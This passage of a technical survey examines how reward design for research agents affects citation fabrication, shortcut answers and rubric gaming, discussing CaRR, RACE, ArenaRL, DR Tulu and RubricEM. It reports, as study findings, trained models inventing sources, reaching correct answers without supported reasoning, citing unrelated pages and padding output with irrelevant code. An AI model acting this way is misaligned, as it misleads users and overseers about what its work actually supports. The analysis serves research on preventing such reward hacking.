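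The first prediction was the most specific test of reward hacking. A model that fabricates only because it can't recall a source should behave much the same whether the source is obscure or doesn't exist. Naboulsi reasoned that if training rewards fabrication, the two cases should differ, because an honest answer looks different in each.

For obscure sources, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final releases, but it rose about as steeply for well-known sources. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size between the two rises, so Naboulsi added three models, which raised the chance to 83%. The expected difference still did not appear, and the estimated rise was now slightly steeper for well-known sources.

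Most of the rise had already happened by the end of supervised training, which involves no reward, so reward hacking by the model itself can't explain most of it. Rewards could still have contributed indirectly if someone had selected the training examples because they looked well sourced.

The results fit the second prediction much better. Asking for citations raised the share of answers with fabrications from 34.2% to 73.7% in trained models, but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models. Asking for a longer answer had a much smaller effect on trained models, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

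Base models rarely cited anything, so their low fabrication rate is not evidence of honesty. Only 5% of answers from one base model contained a citation, compared with 76% of answers from its final release. Qwen2.5-72B, the only base model among the three models added later, often cited sources and behaved like a trained model. Its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations.

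Naboulsi acknowledges a simpler explanation, which is that trained models follow instructions better, so a model that can't look anything up will invent sources when asked for them. The study can't separate this from reward hacking because it never varies the reward.

A carelessly designed reward could make the problem worse, as the test with the simple evaluator shows. The evaluator had access to the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and venues looked. When two answers had the same number of citations, it preferred the trained model only 51.6% of the time. It was rewarding the number of citations, and a reward model could easily learn to do the same.

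The exact rates are uncertain, but the differences between conditions are more reliable. In a hand-checked sample, the procedure caught 78% of false citations, and 78% of the citations it flagged were false. One person assigned all the labels, and partway through the study the reviewing model became more likely to call a citation false.

None of the models could search, either, so the rates don't carry over to deep research agents. But search doesn't remove the problem. Naboulsi cites an earlier finding that commercial legal research tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, even though they searched a case database before answering.

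Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting uncertainty. Training for such tests teaches a model to guess, even when the grader catches every wrong answer.

Some citation rewards also encourage guessing. DR Tulu's doesn't penalize a model for attaching a real snippet on the chance that it supports a claim. Thomson's factuality term scores an irrelevant citation below a missing one, but the difference is so small that guessing still raises the expected reward whenever the chance of full support is above about 5%.

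The two explanations call for different remedies. If fabrication pays because nobody checks, checking that sources exist should help. If it pays because a wrong guess costs no more than silence, a false citation has to cost more than a missing one. Suppose a supported citation earns 1, a missing one 0 and a false one −k. Guessing then pays only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of k = 1, the agent should cite only when it is more than 50% sure, and with k = 3, only when it is more than 75% sure. A very high penalty would make the agent drop claims it could have supported.

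### Rewarding a chain of evidence

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward. Its agents answer short questions that require many steps, and some learned to reach the right answer without completing the steps.

One training question starts with a charity that raises money for three health organizations. Its clues lead through a hospital, a city known for its stone buildings, the city's bus depot and a highway to a scenic road along a river. The question is who took over the road in the early 1970s. An agent rewarded only for correct answers recognized the road, considered Ottawa as the city, gave up on that part and answered "St. Lawrence Parks Commission". The answer is right, so the agent got full reward even though it never identified the city as Kingston, Ontario.

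Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) give credit for the steps. Before training, a language model splits the question into statements about unnamed people, places or organizations, each covering a single step. These statements are the criteria, and an attempt meets one only if it passes three tests:

1. The final response names every hidden entity in the statement.
2. The cited pages fully support the statement with those names filled in. A program takes at most 20 cited addresses and gives the judge the text that the agent retrieved from them.
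3. The statement connects to the final answer through other supported statements. A program checks this by starting at the answer and moving between statements that share an entity.

The reward is the share of criteria that pass all three. Here is the road question reduced to five criteria, with three possible responses:

| Criterion | Shortcut | Missing city | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charity raises money for the hospital | Not named | Supported, but not connected | Passes |
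| The hospital is in the city | Not named | City not named | Passes |
| The city's bus depot gives access to the highway | Not named | City not named | Passes |
| The road was once a section of the highway | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The commission took over the road | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| **Reward** | **2/5** | **2/5** | **5/5** |

The second response correctly identifies the charity and the hospital but receives no more reward than the shortcut, because without the city nothing links them to the road.

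Zhang and colleagues add this reward to the one for a correct answer:

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,O + \alpha\,O\,\frac{C}{C_{\max}}$$

O is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, C is the CaRR reward, C_max is the highest CaRR reward in the group, and α is 0.3. If a group contains the complete response, it scores 1 and the shortcut scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. A wrong answer scores 0, however well the agent documents it. If all answers in a group are correct, a reward for correctness alone gives them all the same score, but this one still gives higher scores to those with better evidence. It can't do this when every attempt takes the same shortcut, because dividing by C_max gives them all a score of 1.

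The team trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 2,234 questions, after a cold start. On four benchmarks of difficult search questions, CaRR beat training on correct answers alone by an average of 8.0 points for the smaller model and 6.0 for the larger one, when the agents had twice as much room for text as in training. These are the smaller model's averages for each variant, calculated from the published scores:

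| Training of the 4B model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cold start only | 30.3 |
| Correct answers only (α = 0) | 28.7 |
| CaRR, α = 0.1 | 30.8 |
| CaRR, α = 0.3 | 36.6 |
| CaRR, α = 0.5 | 32.4 |
| α = 0.3, without the naming test | 34.3 |
| α = 0.3, without the connection test | 31.9 |
| α = 0.3, with CaRR credit for wrong answers too | 27.1 |

Without the connection test, agents learned to find entities that matched individual statements but were unrelated to the answer. Crediting wrong answers was the most harmful. When a group contains few correct answers, a wrong but well-documented answer can score above the group's average, so GRPO reinforces it.

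The results show that naming and connecting the steps helps, but not how much the agent gains from having to support them with sources, because none of these variants removes the citation test.

The evidence on shortcuts comes from BrowseComp questions that all three versions of the larger model answered correctly. These questions had 10.1 criteria on average.

| Training of the 30B model | Pages cited | Criteria with all entities named | Also supported | Also connected |
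|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Correct answers only | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| CaRR | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Rewarding only correct answers made the evidence worse. Of the criteria with all entities named, cited pages supported 78% before reinforcement learning and 71% after it. With CaRR, the share rose to 80%, as expected for an agent trained on this measure. The other agent's decline is informative because both agents started from the same model and differed only in their reward. Naboulsi's study lacked this kind of experiment, although this one concerns unsupported claims, not invented sources. The paper gives no margins of error or number of questions for this comparison.

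Tool use is consistent with the same explanation. Agents trained with the correctness reward made fewer and fewer tool calls during training, while the CaRR agents made more after an initial dip.

Another BrowseComp question shows why support for each claim isn't enough. Agents had to find the nationality of a journalist whom a spy had helped with a novel. The agent trained on correct answers failed to identify the spy, picked the novelist David Ignatius and cited Wikipedia to show that he is American. The citation supports the claim about Ignatius, but nothing links him to the spy. The CaRR agent traced the spy and her family and correctly answered "Australian".

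CaRR training also improved open-ended reports, although the agents had trained only on short-answer questions. On DeepResearch Bench, the larger model scored 37.5 after its cold start, and further training raised this to 39.3 with the correctness reward or 42.0 with CaRR. With CaRR, its insight score rose from 28.9 to 35.9. The earlier finding was that short-answer training doesn't reliably improve reports, but whether it does seems to depend on what the reward covers. Zhang and colleagues report only the benchmark's quality scores, which don't measure citations, so we don't know whether the citations improved too.

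### What each defence costs

| Defence | What it stops | What it costs | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only identifiers of retrieved snippets | Fabricated citations | A simple lookup, plus storage for everything the tools return | Irrelevant and overstated citations |
| Fetch and judge the cited page | Unsupported claims, including those that a snippet seems to support out of context | Downloads that may fail, and a judge that reads long pages | A source that the agent never opened but happened to describe correctly |
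| Require linked evidence, as in CaRR | Shortcuts, and facts unrelated to the answer | Two kinds of judgment per attempt, and questions with a known answer and clear steps | A correct source cited beside the wrong sentence |

The last weakness arises because CaRR's judge reads the text of all cited pages together, so it can confirm that the evidence is somewhere in those pages, but not that the agent put each citation where a reader needs it. The judge seems accurate at checking for support. It agreed with human reviewers on 95.1% of 164 support decisions, though these came from only ten attempts.

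Linked evidence would be hard to extend to open reports. The CSR question has no single answer for a program to start tracing connections from, and a good report may need facts that the question doesn't mention. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may not transfer directly to such questions.

None of the three defences tests the quality of the source. In its answer about the spy, the CaRR agent relied on a fan-run wiki for her husband's career and arrest, and on a personal blog for the moment he lost his cover in Shanghai. Both pages can pass the support test as easily as an archive or a scholarly history. The defences also don't test whether two sources are independent, so a report can cite an article and a copy of it as if they confirmed each other.

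They also don't detect contrary evidence that the agent left out. A judge could look for some of it by comparing the report's main claims with the snippets that the agent retrieved but didn't cite. That would catch the two studies missing from the CSR example, but it would require many more comparisons.

It would not catch evidence that the agent never found, and there may be a lot of it. *TaxoBench* (2026) compares the papers that agents retrieve on a research topic with those that experts cited. The best of seven agents found 20.9% of the papers the experts cited, and the best result in a later test with three newer agents was 25.1%. An agent that finds a quarter of the literature can misrepresent the field even if it cites every source accurately, though not every missing paper contradicts the report.

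## Reference reports as anchors for scoring

A reference report is an existing report, written by an expert or a strong system, on the same question as the report being scored. It serves as the standard of comparison, as the experts' citations did in TaxoBench. The judge can read the two reports side by side and score both, or a model can turn the reference into a list of criteria. Some developers use no outside reference and instead compare the policy's own reports with one another.

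### Why judges drift

A judge model that gives a single long report a score out of ten has no example of a 7 to compare it with. Du and colleagues found in early experiments that models scoring reports this way tend to give them all high scores, which hides differences in quality.

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem grows during training. As the policy improves, its attempts at a question become more alike, and their scores fall in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. On an example question, a judge scored the same group of attempts several times. Its scores for a single attempt varied between rounds about as much as scores for different attempts did within a round. GRPO then amplifies this noise.

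A reference corrects for some of the drift. Suppose a judge scores two reports in separate calls and is stricter in the first. In that call, it gives both report A and the reference a 7. In the second, it gives report B an 8 and the same reference a 9. B has the higher score, but A did better relative to the reference.

### RACE

The DeepResearch Bench quality scores in earlier tables come from a method called RACE (Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation). Once the judge has set the question's weights and criteria under the benchmark's four dimensions, it reads the new report and the reference together and scores both on every criterion. Weighted averages of these marks give each report an overall mark, and the final score is

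$$S = \frac{S_{\text{report}}}{S_{\text{report}} + S_{\text{reference}}}$$

Suppose the reference gets 8 out of 10:

| Report's mark | Share of the reference's mark | RACE score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.333 |
| 7 | 88% | 0.467 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.500 |
| 9 | 113% | 0.529 |
| 10 | 125% | 0.556 |

The benchmark multiplies these scores by 100, so a report as good as the reference scores 50. The formula also narrows the gaps between strong reports. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, the agent trained with preference-based rubrics scored 49.3 and the one trained with GPT-5's rubrics scored 43.4. These scores correspond to about 97% and 77% of the reference's marks, a much wider gap than 5.9 points.

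RACE's narrower range of scores would hardly affect training. GRPO's advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22 for marks of 7, 8 and 9, and −1.25, +0.05 and +1.20 for the corresponding RACE scores. The benefit comes from having the judge score the reference each time.

Experts wrote the benchmark's 100 tasks, but Du and colleagues took the references from the output of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research in April 2025. Mei and colleagues and *VeriTrace* (2026) both mistakenly describe the references as expert reports. Google's agent came first in the original comparison with 48.9, close to the 50 expected when a system is scored against its own earlier reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, and it might favour writing from its own model family, which would inflate both the agent's score and the references' marks.

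To test RACE, Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 annotators with master's degrees and relevant expertise. For each of the 50 Chinese tasks, three annotators scored the reports that four agents had written. The table shows how often each method agreed with the experts on which report in a pair was better.

| Method | Agreement with experts (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge scores each report directly | 58.9 |
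| RACE without a reference | 66.6 |
| RACE with fixed criteria for all questions | 68.3 |
| RACE with the two reports in reverse order | 69.6 |
| RACE without weights | 71.1 |
| Full RACE | 71.3 |
| Experts with one another | 68.4 |

Removing the reference led to a 4.8-point drop, compared with 3.0 for using fixed criteria and 0.2 for dropping the weights. Four agents and 50 tasks give only 300 pairs of reports, so the smaller differences may be noise.

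Full RACE agreed with the experts more often than they agreed with one another. A method that comes close to the average opinion can do this without being a better judge than an expert. Du and colleagues also report a correlation of 99.5% between RACE's average scores and the experts', but it is based on only four agents, and direct scoring reaches 98.9%.

RACE would be expensive as a training reward. Du and colleagues put the cost at $0.13 per query with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. If that covers one report, scoring the 256 reports in each of DR Tulu's 4,000 training steps would cost about $133,000. With o4-mini, the cost falls to $0.04 per query and agreement with the experts hardly changes (70.9%).

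### Turning a reference answer into criteria

Evidence on training with reference-based rewards comes from tasks with shorter answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to answer medical questions without searching. They used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Reward in training | HealthBench score (%) |
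|---|---|
| Mark out of 10, without a reference | 23.9 |
| Mark out of 10, beside a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0 |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from the reference | 35.9 |

Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points. Turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2, bringing the score to about the level reached with rubrics written by people. A rubric written without a reference did no better than comparing answers directly with a reference, although Gunjal and colleagues call even that 0.3-point gap a significant improvement. The set-up in the last row also seems to appear in another of their tests, where it scored 37.2, so differences of about a point are hard to interpret.

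Using a stronger model to write the rubrics can partly make up for not having a reference. In a related test without references, o3-mini's rubrics led to a score of 32.4 and GPT-4o's to 34.2. With references, o3-mini's rubrics led to 35.9, so switching to GPT-4o without references closed about half the gap.

Gunjal and colleagues also built two larger training sets, one in medicine and one in science, each with about 20,000 questions and an average of 7.5 criteria per question. The reference answers came from existing datasets and were written by experts or stronger models. Training on these rubrics beat training on scores given without a reference answer by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench, but its lead over training on scores given with a reference answer was small.

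Rubrics vary in how much they draw on the reference. One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The reference gives a calculated total need of 780 units but recommends about 150 to avoid overcorrection. The rubric follows it closely, with criteria for the formula, the 150 units and the reason for caution.

One science question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and why. The reference answer is a single sentence, "Boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene." Of the rubric's seven criteria, only the one on the direction of the difference comes from that sentence. The model wrote the other six from its own knowledge, as it would for a closed-book rubric, including one on polarity and one on how other substances affect solubility.

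### Turning an expert report into criteria

A long expert report supplies far more material. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) draws 132 tasks in 22 domains from investigative articles by experts. Language models and people turned the articles into 9,430 yes-or-no criteria, about 71 per task, on information recall, analysis and presentation. The human review took over 400 hours, or roughly three hours per task, while the handwritten rubrics of ResearchRubrics took 28 hours per question.

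The strongest systems met fewer than half of the criteria when the benchmark appeared in January 2026. Scores have since risen, and Mercor's leaderboard for a 130-task edition, *DeepResearch Bench II*, lists a top score of 56.1%. Systems are not allowed to consult the article a task is based on, so they have to find its content elsewhere.

Li and colleagues interpret the low scores as a substantial gap between these systems and human experts. But the criteria come from one expert's article, so that article would meet nearly all of them. A second expert who wrote on the same question without seeing the article would choose different facts and might also miss many of the 71 criteria. That expert's score would be a fairer standard for the systems.

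Mei and colleagues report that ResearchQA has 21,400 questions with about 7.5 criteria each. Some criteria come from survey articles, some come from a model's own knowledge, and some check citations.

The same approach can produce training data. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat team, 2026) describes a pipeline that starts from review articles and tests whether an agent could find each fact without them. A program searches for the fact, discards the original article from the results and checks whether any remaining page supports the whole criterion. The team revises criteria with partial support and drops those with none. This avoids penalizing a policy for missing facts it could not find, though a limited search will also reject some facts that a longer one would find. The team's results don't separate the effect of this data from that of the rest of the system.

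### Ranking the policy's own reports

GRPO compares the scores of reports in a group. A judge can instead read two reports side by side and decide which is better. This is often easier than scoring each report separately, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* found it more reliable.

The difficulty is the number of pairs. Comparing every attempt with every other takes 28 comparisons for a group of eight and 120 for a group of sixteen. ArenaRL, a method from Alibaba, gets by with fewer by running a tournament:

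1. **Anchor.** The policy makes one attempt by always choosing the likeliest next token. The other attempts involve some randomness, so they differ.
2. **Seeding.** The judge compares every other attempt with the anchor. It sees the reasoning and tool calls as well as the answers, and scores each pair twice with the order reversed. The scores give a provisional ranking.
3. **Knockout.** The top seed meets the bottom seed, and so on, with the loser of each match dropping out. Seeding keeps the best attempts from eliminating each other early.
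4. **Reward.** Attempts that survive longer rank higher, and average scores from earlier matches separate those that went out in the same round.

With ranks counted from 0, the reward for attempt i in a group of N is

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}$$

and GRPO then standardizes these rewards as usual. Eight attempts need seven comparisons for seeding and seven for the knockout.

Zhang and colleagues tested several formats on travel planning, measuring how often two judges preferred the agent's plan to one from a strong commercial model.

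| Format | Comparisons for eight attempts | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | none | 16.4 |
| Anchor only | 7 | 27.8 |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2 |
| Knockout with seeding | 14 | 32.5 |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9 |

The seeded knockout did almost as well as comparing every pair, with half the comparisons. Comparing each attempt only with the anchor takes even fewer comparisons, but it is poor at separating two attempts that are both slightly better or both slightly worse than the anchor.

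The same team then trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent on 2,216 questions and tested it on 100 others. Some attempts reached the length limit before producing a report, so the win rate counts only finished reports.

| Training | Finished reports (%) | Win rate among them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | 32 | 16.7 |
| GRPO with separate scores | 17 | 25.2 |
| ArenaRL | 99 | 64.3 |

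Much of ArenaRL's advantage is that its agent finishes its reports. GRPO's win rate is based on only 17 reports. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because ArenaRL's judge was given the reasoning and tool calls, while GRPO's judge was given only the answers. Feedback on wasteful searching may train an agent to stop in time, even without a tournament. On writing tasks, which need no tools, ArenaRL averaged 80.3 to GRPO's 73.6, a smaller lead that probably better reflects what ranking itself contributes.

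Ranking also discards information about how far apart the reports are. Suppose one report in a group of eight is excellent and the other seven are equally weak. With accurate scores, the excellent report gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. With ranks, the advantages are always the same:

| Rank | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
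| Advantage | +1.53 | +1.09 | +0.65 | +0.22 | −0.22 | −0.65 | −1.09 | −1.53 |

Training now favours three of the weak reports at random. Ranks produce a full-sized signal even when all eight reports are equally good and accurate scores would produce none. Tournaments therefore reduce noise only where the judge can tell the reports apart.

### A report better than its reference

RACE can give a report more than 50. With the benchmark's own references and GPT-5.5 as the judge, the LongCat system scored 55.25, which means it received about 23% more marks than the references. But the judge's scale has a maximum, which limits the RACE score. A perfect report scores 55.6 if the reference gets 8 out of 10, and only 52.6 if the reference gets 9. Once most reports are near the top of the scale, the judge's marks are again uniformly high.

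When scoring criteria are taken from a reference report, a report that finds an important study the reference missed gets no credit for it, and it loses marks if it leaves out one of the reference's minor points to make room. A policy trained on these scores therefore learns to reproduce the reference's selection of facts.

A developer can replace the references with better ones, but this changes the scale. A report marked 8 scores 50.0 against a reference marked 8 and 47.1 against one marked 9, so old and new results can't be compared. ArenaRL avoids this problem because the policy produces a new anchor for every question, and the anchors improve as the policy does.

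### A different but defensible conclusion

Suppose the reference report on CSR reporting concludes that a company should choose its audience first, while a new report argues that it should start with the disclosures the law requires and widen its audience later. Both positions are reasonable, but a criterion such as "recommends choosing an audience first" gives the new report zero, however good its argument.

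The bicarbonate rubric has the same problem. Giving the dose as 150 units is one of its two most heavily weighted criteria, so an answer that justifies a somewhat different dose loses as many marks as one that gives no dose. This strictness may make sense in medicine, where a wrong dose can harm someone, but it makes less sense for advice on corporate reporting.

RACE's criteria come from the question, so they don't require a report to reach the reference's conclusion. But the judge reads the two reports side by side and may treat the reference's conclusion as correct. The agreement figures don't show whether this happens. A direct test would give the judge pairs of equally good reports with opposite conclusions and swap which one serves as the reference.

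One remedy is to take only checkable facts from the reference and ask separately for a reasoned conclusion. The rubric could require the report to state whom GRI and SASB serve, then recommend an approach and defend it. This rubric would accept either conclusion, but the judge would have to assess the argument without a reference answer, which is the difficulty the reference was meant to avoid.

Another approach is to use several reference reports. Wang and colleagues compared choices of reference report for their financial rubrics and, based on the results, combined requirements from many reports. One criterion is whether a report explains how long a company's advantage can last, whatever answer it gives. Combining reports reduces the influence of one author's preferences, but it can also drop a good point that only one author noticed. For many research questions, nobody has written even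 one expert report.

### A reference that has gone out of date

Research questions often concern things that change. If a reference report gives last year's market share, a criterion based on that figure is outdated, like the one about the black-hole image. Under RACE, the judge sees the old figure in the reference beside this year's figure in the report being scored. Unless the judge has the current figure or the reports date their sources, it can't reliably tell which is current.

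Adding a date to the question solves part of this. "What was SASB's audience in 2024?" still has the same answer years later. For a similar reason, the LongCat pipeline checks the period that each task covers. But an agent trained only on questions with fixed dates gets little practice recognizing outdated sources, which it needs to do when users ask about current matters.

Comparing new attempts with one another removes the old reference, since all of them come from the same search tools at about the same time, but the attempts can still contain outdated facts. If all eight reports repeat last year's market share, one of them still ranks first and gets the full advantage of +1.53.

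## Rubrics that change during training

Ranking a policy's reports against one another keeps the comparison up to date, but the judge still needs criteria. An evolving rubric draws some of them from the reports themselves. During training, a language model reads the reports and writes new criteria that separate the better ones from the worse ones, and a program removes criteria that no longer do so. Shao and colleagues built DR Tulu's training around this method, and two later projects extended it.

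### The case for changing the criteria

A rubric written before training is based on fewer sources than the policy will find during training. DR Tulu's initial criteria come from one search per question, while eight rollouts with three or four tool calls each may find a standard or study that this search missed. But a developer could instead search more thoroughly before training, as DeepRubric does with its tree of documents. The additional information the policy finds may also be minor, and rewarding it can make a report longer without making it better.

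The policy may also learn tricks that the rubric's writer didn't expect. A fixed rubric has no penalty for these, so the policy can exploit them for the rest of training. But many tricks, such as copying and padding, are already known, so a developer can write penalties for them in advance and leave only the unusual ones for an evolving rubric to catch.

A criterion also stops being useful once all eight reports on a question meet it, because GRPO learns only from differences between their scores. New criteria restore those differences, but if the reports are equally good on everything important, the new criteria can reward only trivial differences.

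Shao and colleagues add that the rubric writer has an advantage over the policy even if it is no more capable. The rubric writer is given all eight reports and everything their searches returned, while each rollout has only its own results. It can therefore write a criterion that only one of the eight reports meets. But if all eight reports lack a fact, the rubric will lack it too, unless the rubric writer can supply it from its own training.

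The team tested whether the method needs a stronger evaluator by using Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from, both to judge reports and to write the new criteria. After 1,000 steps, the average over four benchmarks had risen from 53.9 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 when GPT models did both jobs. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on a stronger evaluator. The test probably still relied on a stronger model, since GPT-4.1-mini wrote DR Tulu's initial criteria.

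### DR Tulu's algorithm

1. **Persistent criteria.** Before training, a model writes search-based criteria for each question, and these stay in use throughout. About 4,000 of the 9,000 questions came from an existing dataset with rubrics attached, which serve the same purpose.
2. **Rollouts.** The policy makes eight attempts at the question.
3. **New criteria.** GPT-4.1 receives the question, the eight reports with their search results, and the current criteria. It writes up to five new ones. Positive criteria reward strengths or relevant knowledge that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative criteria penalize faults.
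4. **Scoring.** GPT-4.1-mini scores every report on the persistent criteria, the new ones and any that survived from earlier visits to the question. GRPO then updates the policy.
5. **Selection.** For each criterion that isn't persistent, a program calculates the standard deviation of the eight scores. It removes criteria with a spread of zero and keeps at most five of the rest, those with the largest spread.

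The instructions for the third step tell GPT-4.1 to return nothing if the rubric is already comprehensive, and not to repeat existing criteria or write both a positive and a negative version of the same one. Negative criteria should describe active mistakes, such as confusing correlation with causation, and not just the absence of a strength.

The full run went through its questions about 14.5 times in 4,000 steps, so each question came up roughly every 275 steps. New criteria apply immediately to the reports that prompted them. Those that survive are next used when the question comes up again, and by then the policy may write quite differently.

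The new criteria are about as specific as the search-based ones. In the earlier check with a web-searching model, 52% of them were assertive, and the model found no errors in those. But it again passed unverifiable claims, and criteria based on the policy's search results can repeat a source's mistakes.

### Which criteria survive

Here is the selection step for four made-up reports on the CSR question:

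| Criterion | Scores | Spread | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the audience of each approach | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Removed |
| Explains what AA1000AS requires | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 | Ranks first |
| Compares GRI with SASB | 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | Ranks second |
| Gives evidence on the cost of narrow reporting | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Removed |

Removing the first and last criteria loses no training signal from these four reports, because GRPO cancels any score that all of them share. It also saves calls to the judge. But when the policy later changes, the removed criteria can no longer reward or penalize its reports.

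The last criterion describes something the policy cannot yet do. Suppose one report includes evidence on costs the next time the question comes up in training. If the persistent criteria don't cover that evidence, the report gets credit only if the rubric writer detects the improvement and writes the criterion again. If the program had kept the criterion, the report would have received credit automatically.

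The first criterion describes something the policy has learned, and removing it means the policy is no longer rewarded for doing it. The rubric writer may restore the criterion if only some later reports name the audiences, but if none do, it has no difference between reports to detect. A persistent criterion would at least reward the first report that names the audiences again. DR Tulu's citations became worse after the team switched off the citation reward, which suggests that learned behaviors can fade when they are no longer rewarded.

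Faults that every report shares cause the same difficulty. Shao and colleagues describe negative criteria as a way to catch "common undesirable behaviors". But if all eight reports copy their sources, their scores on a criterion that penalizes copying have zero spread, so the program removes it. The prompt also tells the rubric writer to leave out anything that applies equally to all the reports. Keeping the criterion would not help immediately, because GRPO can penalize a fault only when at least one report avoids it.

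Ranking criteria by spread also favours some differences over others. These are the spreads for eight reports:

| Scores across eight reports | Spread |
|---|---|
| Four get 1, four get 0 | 0.50 |
| Two get 1, six get 0 | 0.43 |
| One gets 1, seven get 0 | 0.33 |
| Four get 1, four get 0.5 | 0.25 |

A criterion based on a discovery that only one report made ranks below any criterion that half the reports fully meet and the other half miss entirely, even a trivial one. Because there are only five places, five trivial criteria can displace the one based on the discovery.

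The selection rule can keep a vague criterion because random scores vary widely. If the judge can't tell what a criterion means and gives 0 or 1 at random, the spread over eight reports averages about 0.46, higher than for a criterion that correctly identifies the two best reports. Scoring each report twice would expose the problem, because a clear criterion would produce nearly the same scores both times. The rule uses only one set of scores, so it depends on the rubric writer to write specific criteria.

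### Python code in a survey paper

Shao and colleagues illustrate the method with a small experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B, without search tools, repeatedly on a single request to write a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a technique in which a language model answers with the help of retrieved documents. Two runs started from the same criterion, that the response should mention the first paper to propose RAG. The rubric stayed fixed in one run and evolved in the other.

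Some responses began to contain Python code. One loads a data file that nobody had supplied, removes duplicate entries and looks for similar answers, as if asked to analyse a questionnaire. The response then describes the code as something that "creates a survey about retrieval-augmented generation". Qwen models have a known tendency to reason in code, but few people writing a rubric for a survey paper would think to forbid it.

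In the run with the evolving rubric, the rubric writer added a negative criterion against the code, and responses with code became less common than in the run with the fixed rubric. The selection rule worked well here because only some responses contained code, so the penalty separated them from the others.

The fixed rubric was a weak baseline, though, because a response could satisfy its only criterion by naming one paper and then fill the rest with anything. DR Tulu's normal rubrics have at least five critical criteria, and a Python script would fail most of them even without a rule against code. The experiment shows that an evolving rubric can catch an unforeseen fault, but not how often a good fixed rubric would miss one.

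### How much the changes add

A larger experiment compared the full evolving rubrics with the persistent criteria alone over 2,500 steps. Without the evolving criteria, the average score on HealthBench, ScholarQA-CS2 and DeepResearch Bench was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened during training. Both versions beat a run with random rewards, which is an important control because Qwen models sometimes improve even when the reward is unrelated to quality.

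Shao and colleagues attribute the widening gap to new knowledge that the policy discovers and the rubric then includes. A simpler possibility is that the evolving rubric's larger number of criteria could explain the gap, since more criteria give finer scores whether or not they change. To separate the two explanations, a developer could write extra criteria from the first eight reports on each question and then keep them fixed. If that version did as well as the evolving one, the benefit would come from reading the reports once, not from continuing to revise the rubric.

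Two points is also small compared with the overall effect of reinforcement learning, which raised DR Tulu's average on the same three benchmarks by about 12 points over 4,000 steps. Most of that improvement would probably have happened with the persistent criteria alone. DeepRubric, whose rubrics never change, reached an average similar to DR Tulu's, so evolving criteria are not necessary for results at this level.

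### RubricEM: criteria for each stage of a run

DR Tulu scores only the finished report, so a good plan gets a low reward if the report is poor. *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) extends evolving rubrics to the whole run. Its agent labels its work as four stages: planning, research, a review of the evidence, and the answer. In the planning stage, it also writes a checklist of what the report should contain.

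Gemini-3-Flash compares eight runs on a question, writes separate criteria for each stage, and scores every run on them. Each stage can keep only two or three evolving criteria, so when there are more, a program removes the ones whose scores vary least. Persistent criteria apply only to the answer.

Each stage's return is its own score plus a share of the scores for the stages after it:

$$G_k = R_k + \sum_{j>k} \lambda_{kj} R_j$$

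Here R_k is the score for stage k, and λ_kj sets how much credit it receives for later stage j. Suppose that all these shares are 0.5, and that run A has a better plan than run B but a worse answer:

| | Plan | Research | Review | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, score | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Run B, score | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Run A, return | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Run B, return | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

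RubricEM compares returns within each stage, so training favours A's plan and B's work in the other three stages. A reward for the answer alone would favour everything in B, including the weak plan.

This helps only if the judge can recognize a good plan. If it gives high scores to plans that merely look thorough, the policy will learn to write those. To check whether the judge was inferring the quality of earlier stages from the answer, Li and colleagues had it rescore 265 runs with the answer hidden. It gave the same mark in 89.9% of 2,045 judgments. The stage scores therefore depend little on the answer, but the judge could still be consistently wrong about what makes a plan good.

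RubricEM also trains the policy to learn from past attempts. After a group of runs, the policy writes several reflections on one of them, with advice for future work. The outside judge scores how useful each reflection would be, and these scores provide a second training signal. The best reflection goes into a store that the policy can use in later attempts.

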